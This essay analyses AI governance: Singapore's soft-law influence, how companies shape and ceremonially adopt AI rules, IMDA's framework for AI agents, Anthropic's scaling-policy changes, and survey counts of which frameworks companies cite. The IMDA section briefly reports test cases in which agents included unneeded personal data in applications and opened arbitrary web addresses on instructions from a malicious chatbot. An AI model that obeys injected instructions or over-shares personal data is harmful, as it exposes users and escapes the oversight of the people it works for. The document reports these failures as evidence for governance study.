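*From Soft Law to Soft Power* (Hagemann, 2024) combines several of these routes into one argument about Singapore and Japan. Soft power is the ability to get what one wants through attraction and persuasion instead of force or payment. A government can issue guidance without waiting for legislation. Its officials then bring a working example to international meetings, which makes them more credible. Other governments build on the example, and the domestic framework gradually becomes part of what is expected across the region.

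For Singapore, his main evidence is the ASEAN guide, which he finds similar to the Model Framework, along with the mapping exercise with NIST and a digital trade agreement with New Zealand and Chile. Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 group of large economies to promote the Hiroshima Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 reaffirmed these the following year under Italy's presidency.

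Japan's example is of little use for judging what small states can do, since Japan has one of the world's largest economies and a permanent seat in the G7. Singapore's example does show that other governments were willing to work with it. But Hagemann does not name a company that changed a rule as a result, and similar principles in two documents are weak evidence that one came from the other. He also works on AI policy at IBM, though he writes in a personal capacity, and a centre that promotes industry self-regulation funded the paper. Both have reasons to welcome an alternative to binding law.

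### Singapore as a price-taker

The Singaporean lawyer Jeffrey Lim reports in *Singapore: Approach to AI governance* that commentators describe the country as a "price-taker" in AI governance, not a "price-setter". In economics, a price-taker is a buyer or seller too small to affect the market price. Large economies can better tolerate any competitiveness they lose through strict rules, whereas Singapore needs a compelling reason to intervene. Siew also describes Singapore as usually a price-taker in technology and media, but thinks AI may be an exception.

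Lim also observes that the principles behind Singapore's guidance "do not break new ground", because they match those already in other published frameworks. If IMDA makes its texts compatible with NIST's and the EU's, and neither of them adjusts anything in return, then Singapore is following rather than leading. The same could be true of its leadership within ASEAN. Allen and colleagues quote the researcher Kristina Fong, who hoped that Singapore would steer ASEAN's guidance towards international standards, including good regulatory principles in the EU's AI Act. If Singapore succeeded, it would be helping to spread the EU's regulatory influence, known as the Brussels effect.

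One reply is that a broker still chooses what to pass on. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, calls this localisation, in which local actors select the foreign ideas that suit them, prune the parts that do not fit, and rebuild the rest around their existing beliefs and institutions. He compares two foreign proposals that ASEAN faced in the 1990s, and in both cases Southeast Asian governments largely decided the outcome. One drew on a European idea of common security, and ASEAN used it to start formal security dialogues among its members and to anchor a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other drew on ideas about humanitarian intervention and would have weakened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. It produced only some weak policy instruments.

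Something similar could happen with AI. A company might follow the suggestion of Singapore's IMDA and track override rates to meet the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight.

This seems like a good answer to the claim that Singapore has no influence, but it doesn't establish leadership beyond the region. Acharya's local actors control what enters their own region, which gives them no particular influence over Washington or Brussels. Large companies can also employ lawyers to translate the EU's rules directly. And a broker's freedom to prune rules may reduce safety. Singapore could pass on the EU's advice about documents and responsibilities but leave out its bans, giving companies across Southeast Asia a compatible but much weaker set of rules.

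### Signs of leading and of following

Long warns that derivative power is difficult to prove because the researcher has to show what the great power would have done without the small state. It is difficult to prove that a small state's guidance changed a company's policy for the same reason. A researcher would need to reconstruct the company's decision from drafts, dates and interviews.

The first is a provision that appears in Singapore before it appears elsewhere. It should be distinctive, like the one on override rates, because everyone draws general principles such as transparency from the same sources. Another candidate is Singapore's guidance on assessing and reducing toxic output. A comparison of six jurisdictions' rules for generative AI, co-written by one of Allen's co-authors, found that only Singapore covered this fully. If a later text elsewhere used similar wording, and its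 drafting records cited Singapore's, copying would be the most likely explanation. The dates alone would not show copying, because two agencies can get the same idea from the same company.

Researchers should also look for companies that use the guidance outside Singapore. A bank based in Singapore has local reasons to follow IMDA, especially since, as Allen and colleagues point out, the government can legislate quickly if it decides soft law is not enough. An American company that applied a Singaporean provision to its staff in Ohio would not have those reasons. The evidence would be even stronger if no American or European rule required the same thing at the time.

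The third sign is a change the company made because of the guidance, such as a new approval step, an extra test or a delayed launch. The banks that used the Model Framework to validate their existing rules may not have changed anything. A researcher would want to compare their rules from before and after they used the framework, and talk to anyone who rewrote them, before counting the banks as followers of Singapore.

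NIST's current revision is meant to drop references to misinformation, which Singapore's framework for generative AI treats as a serious threat. This difference may provide a useful test of whether Singapore is leading or following. If IMDA quietly drops the subject to stay aligned, it is following. It would be good evidence of leadership if IMDA kept the subject and American companies kept the matching checks, citing Singapore as the reason. The EU's rules on labelling AI-generated content could also explain why companies kept the checks, so those with little business in Europe would provide the clearest evidence.

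## The case that companies write the rules and adopt mainly their form

In the first two accounts, companies follow rules made in Brussels or Singapore. In a third account, they also help draft the frameworks they later announce they have adopted. They most readily adopt the visible parts, such as a committee or a policy document, and are much slower to accept limits on what they build or sell.

The claim that companies write the rules is separate from the claim that they adopt mainly the rules' form. A company could help write a strict rule and then obey it, or copy the form of a rule it did not help write. But a company that comments on a draft usually knows which provisions it can meet cheaply and has an obvious reason to favour them.

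### Ceremonial structures and decoupling

The idea that organisations adopt form without substance comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and firms often adopt formal structures because funders, regulators and customers believe that any properly run organisation has them, rather than because the structures coordinate work efficiently, which was the usual explanation. They called such beliefs rationalised myths. A myth in this sense may be true, but organisations act on it without checking whether it works for them. Those that conform gain legitimacy, which helps them attract money and survive.

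A structure chosen for its appearance can interfere with the work. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, or keeping the structure while doing their daily work separately from it. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals, and count procedures instead of results. They also keep inspections light, because closer ones might expose the gap between structure and practice. Decoupling can happen without a conspiracy, and many of the people involved may sincerely believe that the structure works.

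Suppose a company announces that a human approves every sensitive action by its AI agents. If each reviewer approves 400 requests a day, spending two seconds on each, the company has an approval step but very little oversight. IMDA advises companies to track override rates and response times to catch this, since a very low override rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping requests.

Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) describes another kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy faithfully but it does not achieve its purpose. The company's reviewers might read every request carefully and still not know enough to recognise a dangerous one. An auditor who only checked whether staff followed the procedure would miss this problem.

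### Edelman's sequence, with an AI ethics committee

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how such structures can change what a law means. Her main example was American discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as signs of compliance. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

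She sets out the sequence in *Working Law* (2016). For a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, it might go like this:

1. Authorities issue an ambiguous rule. They tell companies to treat applicants fairly, without saying how large a difference in rejection rates is acceptable.
2. Professionals interpret the rule. Lawyers and consultants warn their clients about the risks and recommend an AI ethics committee as the safe response.
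3. The structure spreads. Companies set up committees because their rivals have them, and a company without one starts to look careless.
4. Managers fold the rule into business aims. The committee weighs fairness against reputation, cost and the launch date. It can advise the product team but cannot overrule it.
5. People with complaints turn to the structure. An employee who suspects that the software rejects too many older applicants goes to the committee instead of a regulator. The committee treats this as a misunderstanding, and the employee lets it drop.
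6. Outside authorities defer to the structure. A court or regulator accepts the committee's existence as evidence that the company acted fairly, and the next edition of the guidance recommends having one.

The company can now comply without anyone having compared the rejection rates.

There is good evidence for the last step in Edelman's own field. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout, or when the case depended on features of the organisation they could not observe directly. AI may well create more cases of the second type, because a judge cannot easily see how a model ranks applicants.

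The theory needs some adjusting for soft law. No court decides whether a company has complied with the Model Framework, so auditors, customers and the issuing agency judge compliance instead. They may defer to the company more easily than judges do, since they rarely have to hear from the person harmed. However, a company that faces no lawsuit under a framework has less reason to build a compliance structure to protect itself.

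If this account is right, it matters little who issued a framework. Companies would adopt responsibilities and documents from Singaporean, American and international texts alike, and resist any threshold that would stop a product, whoever proposed it. The account would be much weaker if many companies adopted a costly limit that none of them had proposed and no law required.

### How IMDA revised its framework for AI agents

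Comparing the January and May versions of IMDA's framework for AI agents may show how companies influenced it. Some of that influence was already present in January. IMDA thanked no individual firms in that version but wrote that it had worked with "leading companies" to collect current best practices. The footnotes show that IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components from documents by two Singaporean agencies and the American AI developer Anthropic. They also refer readers to the consultancy PwC on giving agents only the tools they need, and to Microsoft on what to test.

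IMDA also asked for feedback and for case studies of good practice. In the acknowledgements of the May version, IMDA names 62 contributors under "Industry" and eight government agencies. The industry list includes Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mastercard, many small start-ups, and a few bodies that are not companies, such as the Singapore Computer Society. It includes no trade union or consumer association, although two of the case studies are about software that helps screen job applicants.

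The January version had no full case studies. The May version has 13 involving companies and two from government bodies. Four of the company cases give a sense of the range:

- PwC Singapore explains who answers for an AI system that drafts internal reports, from the person who owns the project to the specialists who check the text.
- Workday tells users what its recruiting agent can and cannot do. The agent may summarise candidates but may not make hiring decisions.
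- Tencent, a Chinese technology company, requires human approval by default before its coding agent edits files or runs commands. Users can relax the settings for lower-risk projects.
- Google and three Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In a significant number of cases, an agent filling in applications for social assistance included personal details that were not needed. In another test, agents sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses on instructions from a malicious chatbot.

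The PwC and Workday cases fit the third account well because they are mostly about responsibilities and disclosure. Google's case fits it poorly, since a company interested only in appearances would not want to publish those failures. The document also describes firm limits, such as those at Dayos, a Singapore-based software company that does not let its agent touch security changes or software releases, which belong to a category that makes up about 10% of its support requests. None of the companies describes a test result that stopped a whole product from launching, but IMDA had asked for good practice, so they had little reason to send in such a story.

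The changes in IMDA's advice are harder to trace because IMDA credits companies for case studies, not for wording. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* credits some of the additions to Rajesh Sreenivasan, head of the Singaporean law firm's technology practice, but does not specify which. The firm is missing from IMDA's acknowledgements, so either the list is incomplete or Sreenivasan contributed through another organisation.

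| Change in the May version | Link to a contributor | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Company case studies | IMDA names the companies | Certain |
| Unspecified additions | Rajah & Tann credits its partner | Direct, but not to any particular passage |
| Using companies' existing identity systems to keep track of agents | A new footnote cites products from Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud, both on the list of contributors | Suggestive |
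| Risks from several agents working together | A new footnote cites the Gradient Institute, also on the list | Suggestive |
| Separating firms that provide platforms from firms that build agents on them | General statement about feedback | Unknown |
| Tracking override rates and response times | General statement about feedback | Unknown |

The last row could weaken the argument that Singapore leads by publishing usable guidance. In January, IMDA advised companies only to audit human oversight regularly. IMDA added specific measures, such as override rates, after the feedback. If a multinational suggested those measures, its use of them would not be evidence of Singapore's influence.

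The revision added many controls rather than weakening the framework. IMDA now advises companies to block an agent's action by default when no human is available to approve it, and to keep logs that nobody can delete. It prefers enforced limits on an agent's access over written instructions that the agent might ignore. It also tells companies to demand more disclosure from outside suppliers of agents. Those suppliers probably did not want this, though their customers may have. In both versions, the company decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable, so the revision sets no fixed threshold for stopping a deployment. The published text does not show whether a contributor proposed one.

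### From company policy to law

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have influenced the rules more directly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

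Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These commitments were voluntary, but California and New York later made publishing such policies a legal duty, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for a similar framework.

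In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. They describe these frameworks as a foundation for the new rules. In a post explaining its latest policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that such policies would become industry standards or inform AI laws.

This resembles Edelman's last step, in which authorities accept structures built by companies as the definition of compliance. Frontier developers, however, built theirs before there was a law to interpret. A duty to publish a safety policy can still force a secretive company to explain itself, but it doesn't determine how strict the policy must be.

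### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic's policy originally included the kind of limit that companies are said to avoid. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

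Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It moved some stricter ones it had planned, such as security against theft by state-backed hackers, to the industry-wide list. It gave several reasons for the change:

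- The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
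- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest levels. The research organisation RAND considers its top standard for protecting models "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

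Williams and Freund also point out that the commitment was never as firm as many people believed. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

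Anthropic changed its promise in public, so this was not strictly decoupling, in which a company keeps a promise on paper but ignores it once it becomes expensive. The change still fits the broader claim that companies adopt mainly the form of the rules, because Anthropic removed a limit and added documents. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. It meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it could drop the pause from its voluntary policy without rewriting the document that the law requires.

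Anthropic kept some conditional limits in version 3.0. It promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay such a model if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures that it had not yet matched. "Highly capable" is a demanding condition, since the model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

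Anthropic has also since voluntarily delayed its latest AI model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision to delay training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed the release, not the training, and that its shares rose on the news.

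A company can pause without having promised to, and Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remained free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). Without a promise, however, outsiders cannot predict a pause or hold the company to one. Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improved to match. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies resist every limit, but it is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a limit has to bind its rivals too.

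### In defence of company authorship

It is unclear who else could have written much of this. Companies that run AI agents often see how the agents fail before any regulator does. An agency working alone might have required human approval for every action, which IMDA considers impractical at scale and likely to produce tired reviewers who approve everything. Anthropic itself did not know how to interpret the tests for its biological thresholds, which suggests that a regulator could not simply have picked a better number.

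But governments can acquire some of this knowledge themselves. GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in phases and at first barred them from connecting to outside tools. A regulator with access to that experience does not have to rely on a company's claims about what is feasible. It can also consult people who have no product to sell, such as academic researchers or job applicants whom an agent will screen.

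Companies may also be more likely to follow a rule they helped write, because it suits their systems and they would be embarrassed to abandon it. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account of its success, but the safeguards did take money and effort. The pause is a counterexample, since Anthropic wrote that rule too. Helping to write a rule probably makes a company more willing to follow it if the company can afford to, but has much less effect if following the rule would let a competitor overtake it.

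A structure that a company adopts for show can still come to influence what the company does. An ethics officer appointed for appearances has a career interest in making the job matter, and gives worried employees someone to approach. Some evidence for this comes from the field Edelman studied. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Training managers about bias did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, through committees, dedicated staff or plans with targets, worked considerably better and made the other programmes more effective.

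An AI ethics committee may place real limits on a company or exist mainly in form, depending largely on the powers it gains after its launch. Anthropic's policy provides an example. In April 2026 the company authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust did not gain the power to stop a model's release, which would have been much closer to the kind of limit companies have been slow to accept.

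## Which frameworks companies say they follow

If companies follow the rules of the largest market, they should name the EU AI Act most often. If they choose frameworks for usable guidance, they should also name NIST's and Singapore's regularly. If they prefer to write their own rules, many will name no outside text.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, contains the largest count so far of the frameworks companies say they follow. The two organizations run the AI Company Data Initiative (AICDI), which records what companies disclose about AI. Only 13% of the companies it covers name a governance framework, and just over half of those name the EU AI Act.

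### How AICDI collects its data

AICDI's pilot year covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Its researchers gathered annual and sustainability reports, web pages on responsible AI, and privacy and cybersecurity policies. A large language model read the documents and filled in a questionnaire for each company. The researchers instructed it to answer only where a document gave clear and explicit evidence, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate notes field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. AICDI also invited companies to correct or add to their entries.

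The sample leans towards large companies. AICDI gave more places to sectors where it thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, then picked companies within each sector by market value and number of employees. It aimed for roughly 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. Investors could also nominate companies, which replaced lower-ranked ones. Since large companies usually publish more about AI, the share that names a framework is probably lower among companies in general.

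The strict instructions make the model more likely to miss a citation than to invent one. A company that organises its rules around NIST's four functions but never says so publicly looks the same in the data as a company with no rules. Language could also cause missed citations, because 43% of the sample is in Asia and the published method does not cover how AICDI handled non-English documents.

Errors matter most for frameworks that few companies name. The method gives no error rate, but if the model wrongly credited one company in 100 with naming a standard, it would add about 30 companies to that standard's total.

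### What the companies named

AICDI publishes percentages, which can make the numbers seem larger than they are. The table converts them into approximate numbers of companies.

| Framework | Share of companies that name any framework | Approximate number | Share of all 2,972 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any framework | 100% | 386 | 13% |
| EU AI Act | 53% | 205 | 7% |
| NIST AI RMF | 12% | 46 | 2% |
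| ISO/IEC standards on AI | 10% | 39 | 1% |
| "Other" | 43.6% | 168 | 6% |

The 13% is rounded, so the number of companies naming any framework could be between about 372 and 401. The counts for the NIST AI RMF and the ISO/IEC standards differ by only about seven companies, which is too few to rank one above the other. The EU AI Act's lead is much more certain, since more than four times as many companies name it as name the NIST AI RMF.

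Among companies that name a framework, about three quarters name only one, and the average is 1.37. These figures probably understate use of the voluntary texts. A company bound by the Act has an obvious reason to mention it, but may leave out the NIST or ISO/IEC document its staff used to work out how to comply.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe many of the "other" answers as internal or non-standard approaches. This gives some support to the idea that companies prefer to write their own rules so that they can't fall short of someone else's. The gap between having a strategy and naming a framework also supports this idea. Of the companies, 43.7% have an AI strategy or guidelines, but only about 27% of those name a framework. In energy, about 25% of companies have a strategy and 3% name a framework. In communication services, which includes telecoms and media, the figures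 are 65% and 34%.

Singapore's Model Framework may also be counted under "other". The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima Process and UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics as examples of the listed options. If Singapore's framework was not on the list, at most about 168 companies named it. The real number is probably much lower and might be zero. After the Act, the most cited texts were NIST's and the ISO/IEC standards, so if analysts sorted the "other" answers by name, no more than about 39 companies can have cited Singapore's.

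### Why 13% is the right figure

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also give a much higher figure, 28.7%, for the share of companies that adhere to at least one framework. In the next sentence, they write that nearly nine in ten companies name none, which does not fit the 28.7% figure. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, an investment trade press article, gives 13%, and the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a launch notice, gives "one in ten".

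The sector figures show that 28.7% must be a mistake. AICDI gives rates for five sectors:

| Sector | Companies in the sample | Share that name a framework | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication services | 244 | 34.4% | 84 |
| Information technology | 355 | 26.6% | 94 |
| Financials | 192 | 24.1% | 46 |
| Industrials | 355 | 9.7% | 34 |
| Energy | 278 | 2.9% | 8 |

That makes about 267 of 1,424 companies. For the overall figure to reach 28.7%, about 38% of the companies in the other six sectors would have to name a framework. This is higher than the rate in communication services, the top sector in the table, but AICDI reports rates below 15% for most of the remaining sectors.

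The same number appears again a few pages later with a different meaning. Of the companies that report any AI impact assessment, 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. Someone probably copied the number into the wrong place.

### Companies based outside the EU

In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published a follow-up analysis of the companies that cite the EU AI Act. According to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 47% of them have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3% of the dataset.

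North America accounts for just under 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, Asia for about 28%, and European countries outside the EU, mainly the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, for about 24%. The Asian figure must be a share of the non-EU total, although Hajdari calls it a citation rate. If 28% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the dataset cited the Act, that would be 358 companies, more than AICDI found worldwide.

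The regions look quite different once the number of companies that AICDI examined in each is taken into account.

| Headquarters | Approximate number citing the Act | Share of the region's companies in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 109 | At least 16% |
| European countries outside the EU | 23 | At most 18% |
| North America | 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 27 | 2% |
| Latin America, Africa and Australasia | 8 | 3% |

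The two European rows are bounds rather than exact figures because AICDI counts the United Kingdom separately but groups Switzerland and Norway with the EU. Even so, a company in the EU is more than twice as likely to cite the Act as one in North America, and about eight times as likely as one in Asia.

Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and communication services and financial companies together make up another 29%. About 34 companies, or 35% of the group, are American, and roughly 18 of those are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the dataset cites the Act, the highest rate of any American sector.

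The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but strongest where companies have most to gain in the European market. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second fits the cost comparison behind the Brussels effect, but also the simpler explanation that these companies have to obey the Act.

### Why a company outside the EU may still be bound

Hajdari opens by saying that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. This is a common misreading of the 47% figure, which records where companies have their headquarters, not whether the law covers them. The same article later mentions the Act's legal reach beyond the EU.

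Many of the 96 non-EU companies that cite the Act are probably covered by it. The largest group of them is in the technology industry, and Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, describes American technology companies as the leading suppliers of both AI models and AI systems to the EU. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and treats the Act's reach as a burden on those companies, not as evidence of its appeal.

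Greenleaf treats this kind of direct legal reach as a separate effect from voluntary extension. AICDI's count cannot separate them, as three invented companies show:

- A Californian company sells CV-screening software to employers in France. The Act covers it, so it cites the Act as it would any other law.
- A Japanese manufacturer uses AI only in its warehouses at home. A German customer asks all its suppliers for a statement on the Act, and the manufacturer writes one.
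- A Canadian retailer with no business in Europe borrows the Act's risk tiers for its own policy because they are convenient.

Each company would add one to the number of non-EU companies citing the Act, but only the retailer has adopted EU rules without pressure from a law or a customer. At most, then, about 96 companies in this dataset are evidence of voluntary spread, and the true number may be far smaller. The Californian company might also choose to use its EU procedures for American employers, which would be a real Brussels effect, but no one could tell that from the citation alone.

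Sorting companies by headquarters can also cause the opposite error. An EU company that uses AI only for spam filtering has almost no duties under the Act. If it assesses all its software by the Act's categories, it does more than the law requires, but the follow-up still groups it with the other EU-based companies.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models causes similar confusion. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of it to keep their access to the European market. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code helps companies meet have applied to providers of these models since August 2025, so a company deciding whether to sign is mostly choosing how to show compliance.

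The Act can also bind companies that do not mention it. Four in five American IT companies in the dataset do not cite it, but at least some of them probably have users in Europe.

### How one company words it

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs the exchange and sells financial data, describes its AI principles as "consistent with global regulatory frameworks for AI" in *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Data* (2025), a paper written with the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Its examples are the EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and the NIST AI RMF. Only the Act is a regulation, and the other two are voluntary. A reader who did not know this could easily assume that all three bind the company.

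"Consistent with" is also a modest claim, because LSEG could have written its principles first and found afterwards that they did not conflict with any of the three texts. AICDI would have to decide whether such a sentence counts as adherence. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO use "adhere", "align" and "commit" for the same 13%.

LSEG's principles themselves give more evidence of their source. They match, one for one, the seven qualities of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework. LSEG wants AI to be accurate and reliable; accountable and auditable; safe; secure and resilient; interpretable and explainable; privacy-enhanced; and "fair with bias managed". Several are identical to NIST's, including the unusual "privacy-enhanced". LSEG replaced "valid" with "accurate" and "transparent" with "auditable", and dropped "harmful" from NIST's "fair with harmful bias managed".

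So a British company almost certainly took its principles from a voluntary American framework, directly or through an adviser, although it named a European law first. A citation count would count each of the three texts once. This is a single case, but it suggests that AICDI's figures understate NIST's influence on what companies write, and that comparing wording is a better way to trace a framework than counting citations.

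A company may also name a law without liking it. The same paper describes growing regulatory burdens as holding back the use of AI in many markets.

### What other surveys add

In spring 2024, the IAPP, an association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 of them in 45 countries and territories. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that 77% of respondents were at organisations already working on AI governance. Among organisations that used AI, the figure was close to 90%.

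This is far from AICDI's 13%, but the IAPP asked governance professionals about work in progress, while AICDI looked for a named framework in public documents. People in organisations with no interest in the subject were also less likely to take part. Even so, much AI governance probably happens in companies that never say publicly which framework they use.

Fuelle and Sentinella also treat confidence in complying with the EU AI Act as one sign of a mature governance programme. The survey asked about this before the Act had entered into force. People in the field were already using the law as a benchmark, including those in countries where it might not apply to their employer. But 49% of respondents said that poor understanding of compliance obligations within their organisation was a challenge, so people who referred to the Act early did not necessarily know what it required.

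The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social impact, tracks how many of 200 large technology companies publish their own AI principles. The number rose from 33 in 2021 to 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024, according to its report *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The share of these principles that explicitly include human rights fell from 60% in 2023 to 53% in 2024, but the number that did so rose from about 31 to about 38 because more companies had principles.

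From September 2022, a coalition of investors organised by the alliance pressed 44 companies to disclose their AI principles, and 19 did so for the first time within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition that it had caused or hastened their decision. Some of the 19 would probably have published anyway, since other technology companies were doing so in the same years without being targeted. Still, these cases show that a company can publish AI rules because its shareholders ask, with little influence from a regulator or a framework.

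Developers of advanced AI can voluntarily report how they apply the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, and the OECD publishes their answers under their names. The questionnaire has seven sections and takes three to four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD does not certify that a developer follows the code, and it warns in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks".

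The answers in these reports may show which frameworks developers draw on. A developer has to explain how it identifies and manages risks, and any borrowing from NIST's categories or IMDA's advice on agents may be visible in the text, as it is with LSEG. Counting the reports would not show how popular the Hiroshima code is compared with the NIST AI RMF or the EU AI Act, since every developer that files one has already chosen to engage with the code.

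### Whether the Act caused the citations

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework if the law requires it. There is a reasonable case for this. About 46 companies in the whole dataset name NIST's framework, while about 38 in North America alone name the EU AI Act. This would be surprising without the Act's legal force, because NIST's framework is free, came out more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, and comes from the country with the most large technology companies.

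The EU AI Act has demonstrably led companies to mention it, but, as the Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* puts it, "Influence is not the same as impact." The article argues that a single worldwide system based on the Act is often the safest choice for a global company. That may be true, but a list of companies that cite the Act does not show how many have adopted such a system.

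Regional comparisons have a similar weakness. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) analyses 1,000 companies from AICDI and finds that published AI policies and dedicated governance teams are generally more common in Europe, the Middle East and Africa than elsewhere. Only 38% of companies in the Americas had published a policy. Fowler, the foundation's director of responsible business, thinks the European lead is "likely driven" by the Act. The Act may well have driven it, but the GDPR may also have contributed, since European companies have had to comply with it since 2018 and many already had privacy staff who could take on AI. European companies may also publish more about their conduct in general, which would give AICDI's language model more text to search.

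The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties, which did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, could help separate these explanations. AICDI's first dataset describes 2025, when companies still expected the high-risk duties to begin in August 2026. If legal deadlines drive the citations, companies that make recruitment or credit-scoring software should now mention the Act less often or describe their preparations more vaguely, while developers of general-purpose models should mention it as they did before. If both groups keep citing it as often as they did, customers, investors or habit probably explain the citations better than the deadlines do.

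A researcher could also read the 96 non-EU companies' documents one by one, which would take a few weeks at most. For each company, they would need to know whether it sells AI in the EU, whether it mentioned the Act before it had a legal reason to, and whether it applies the Act's rules worldwide or only "where applicable". A company with no European business that rewrote its own rules to match the Act would be much better evidence of voluntary spread than many more citations.

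## How far Singapore's framework reaches beyond Singapore

The AICDI data suggest that few companies, if any, name Singapore's Model Framework in public. Most of the other evidence comes from lists of participating companies that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have published since 2020. A company could get onto these lists by supplying a supportive quote, joining the Foundation, or letting an outside firm test one of its products.

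The table grades each list by the strongest form of adoption it shows, on a five-level scale from citing a framework to passing an outside audit.

| Singapore's record | Number | Strongest form of adoption shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model Framework "taken up", January 2020 | 15 organisations | Internal rules at a few companies, though the framework may not have caused them |
| AI Verify launch, May 2022 | 10 companies | Testing, by an unknown number of the ten |
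| AI Verify Foundation members, 2026 | 9 premier, more than 180 general | Citation |
| Assurance Pilot and Sandbox, to May 2026 | 30 applications | Testing, with an outside firm |
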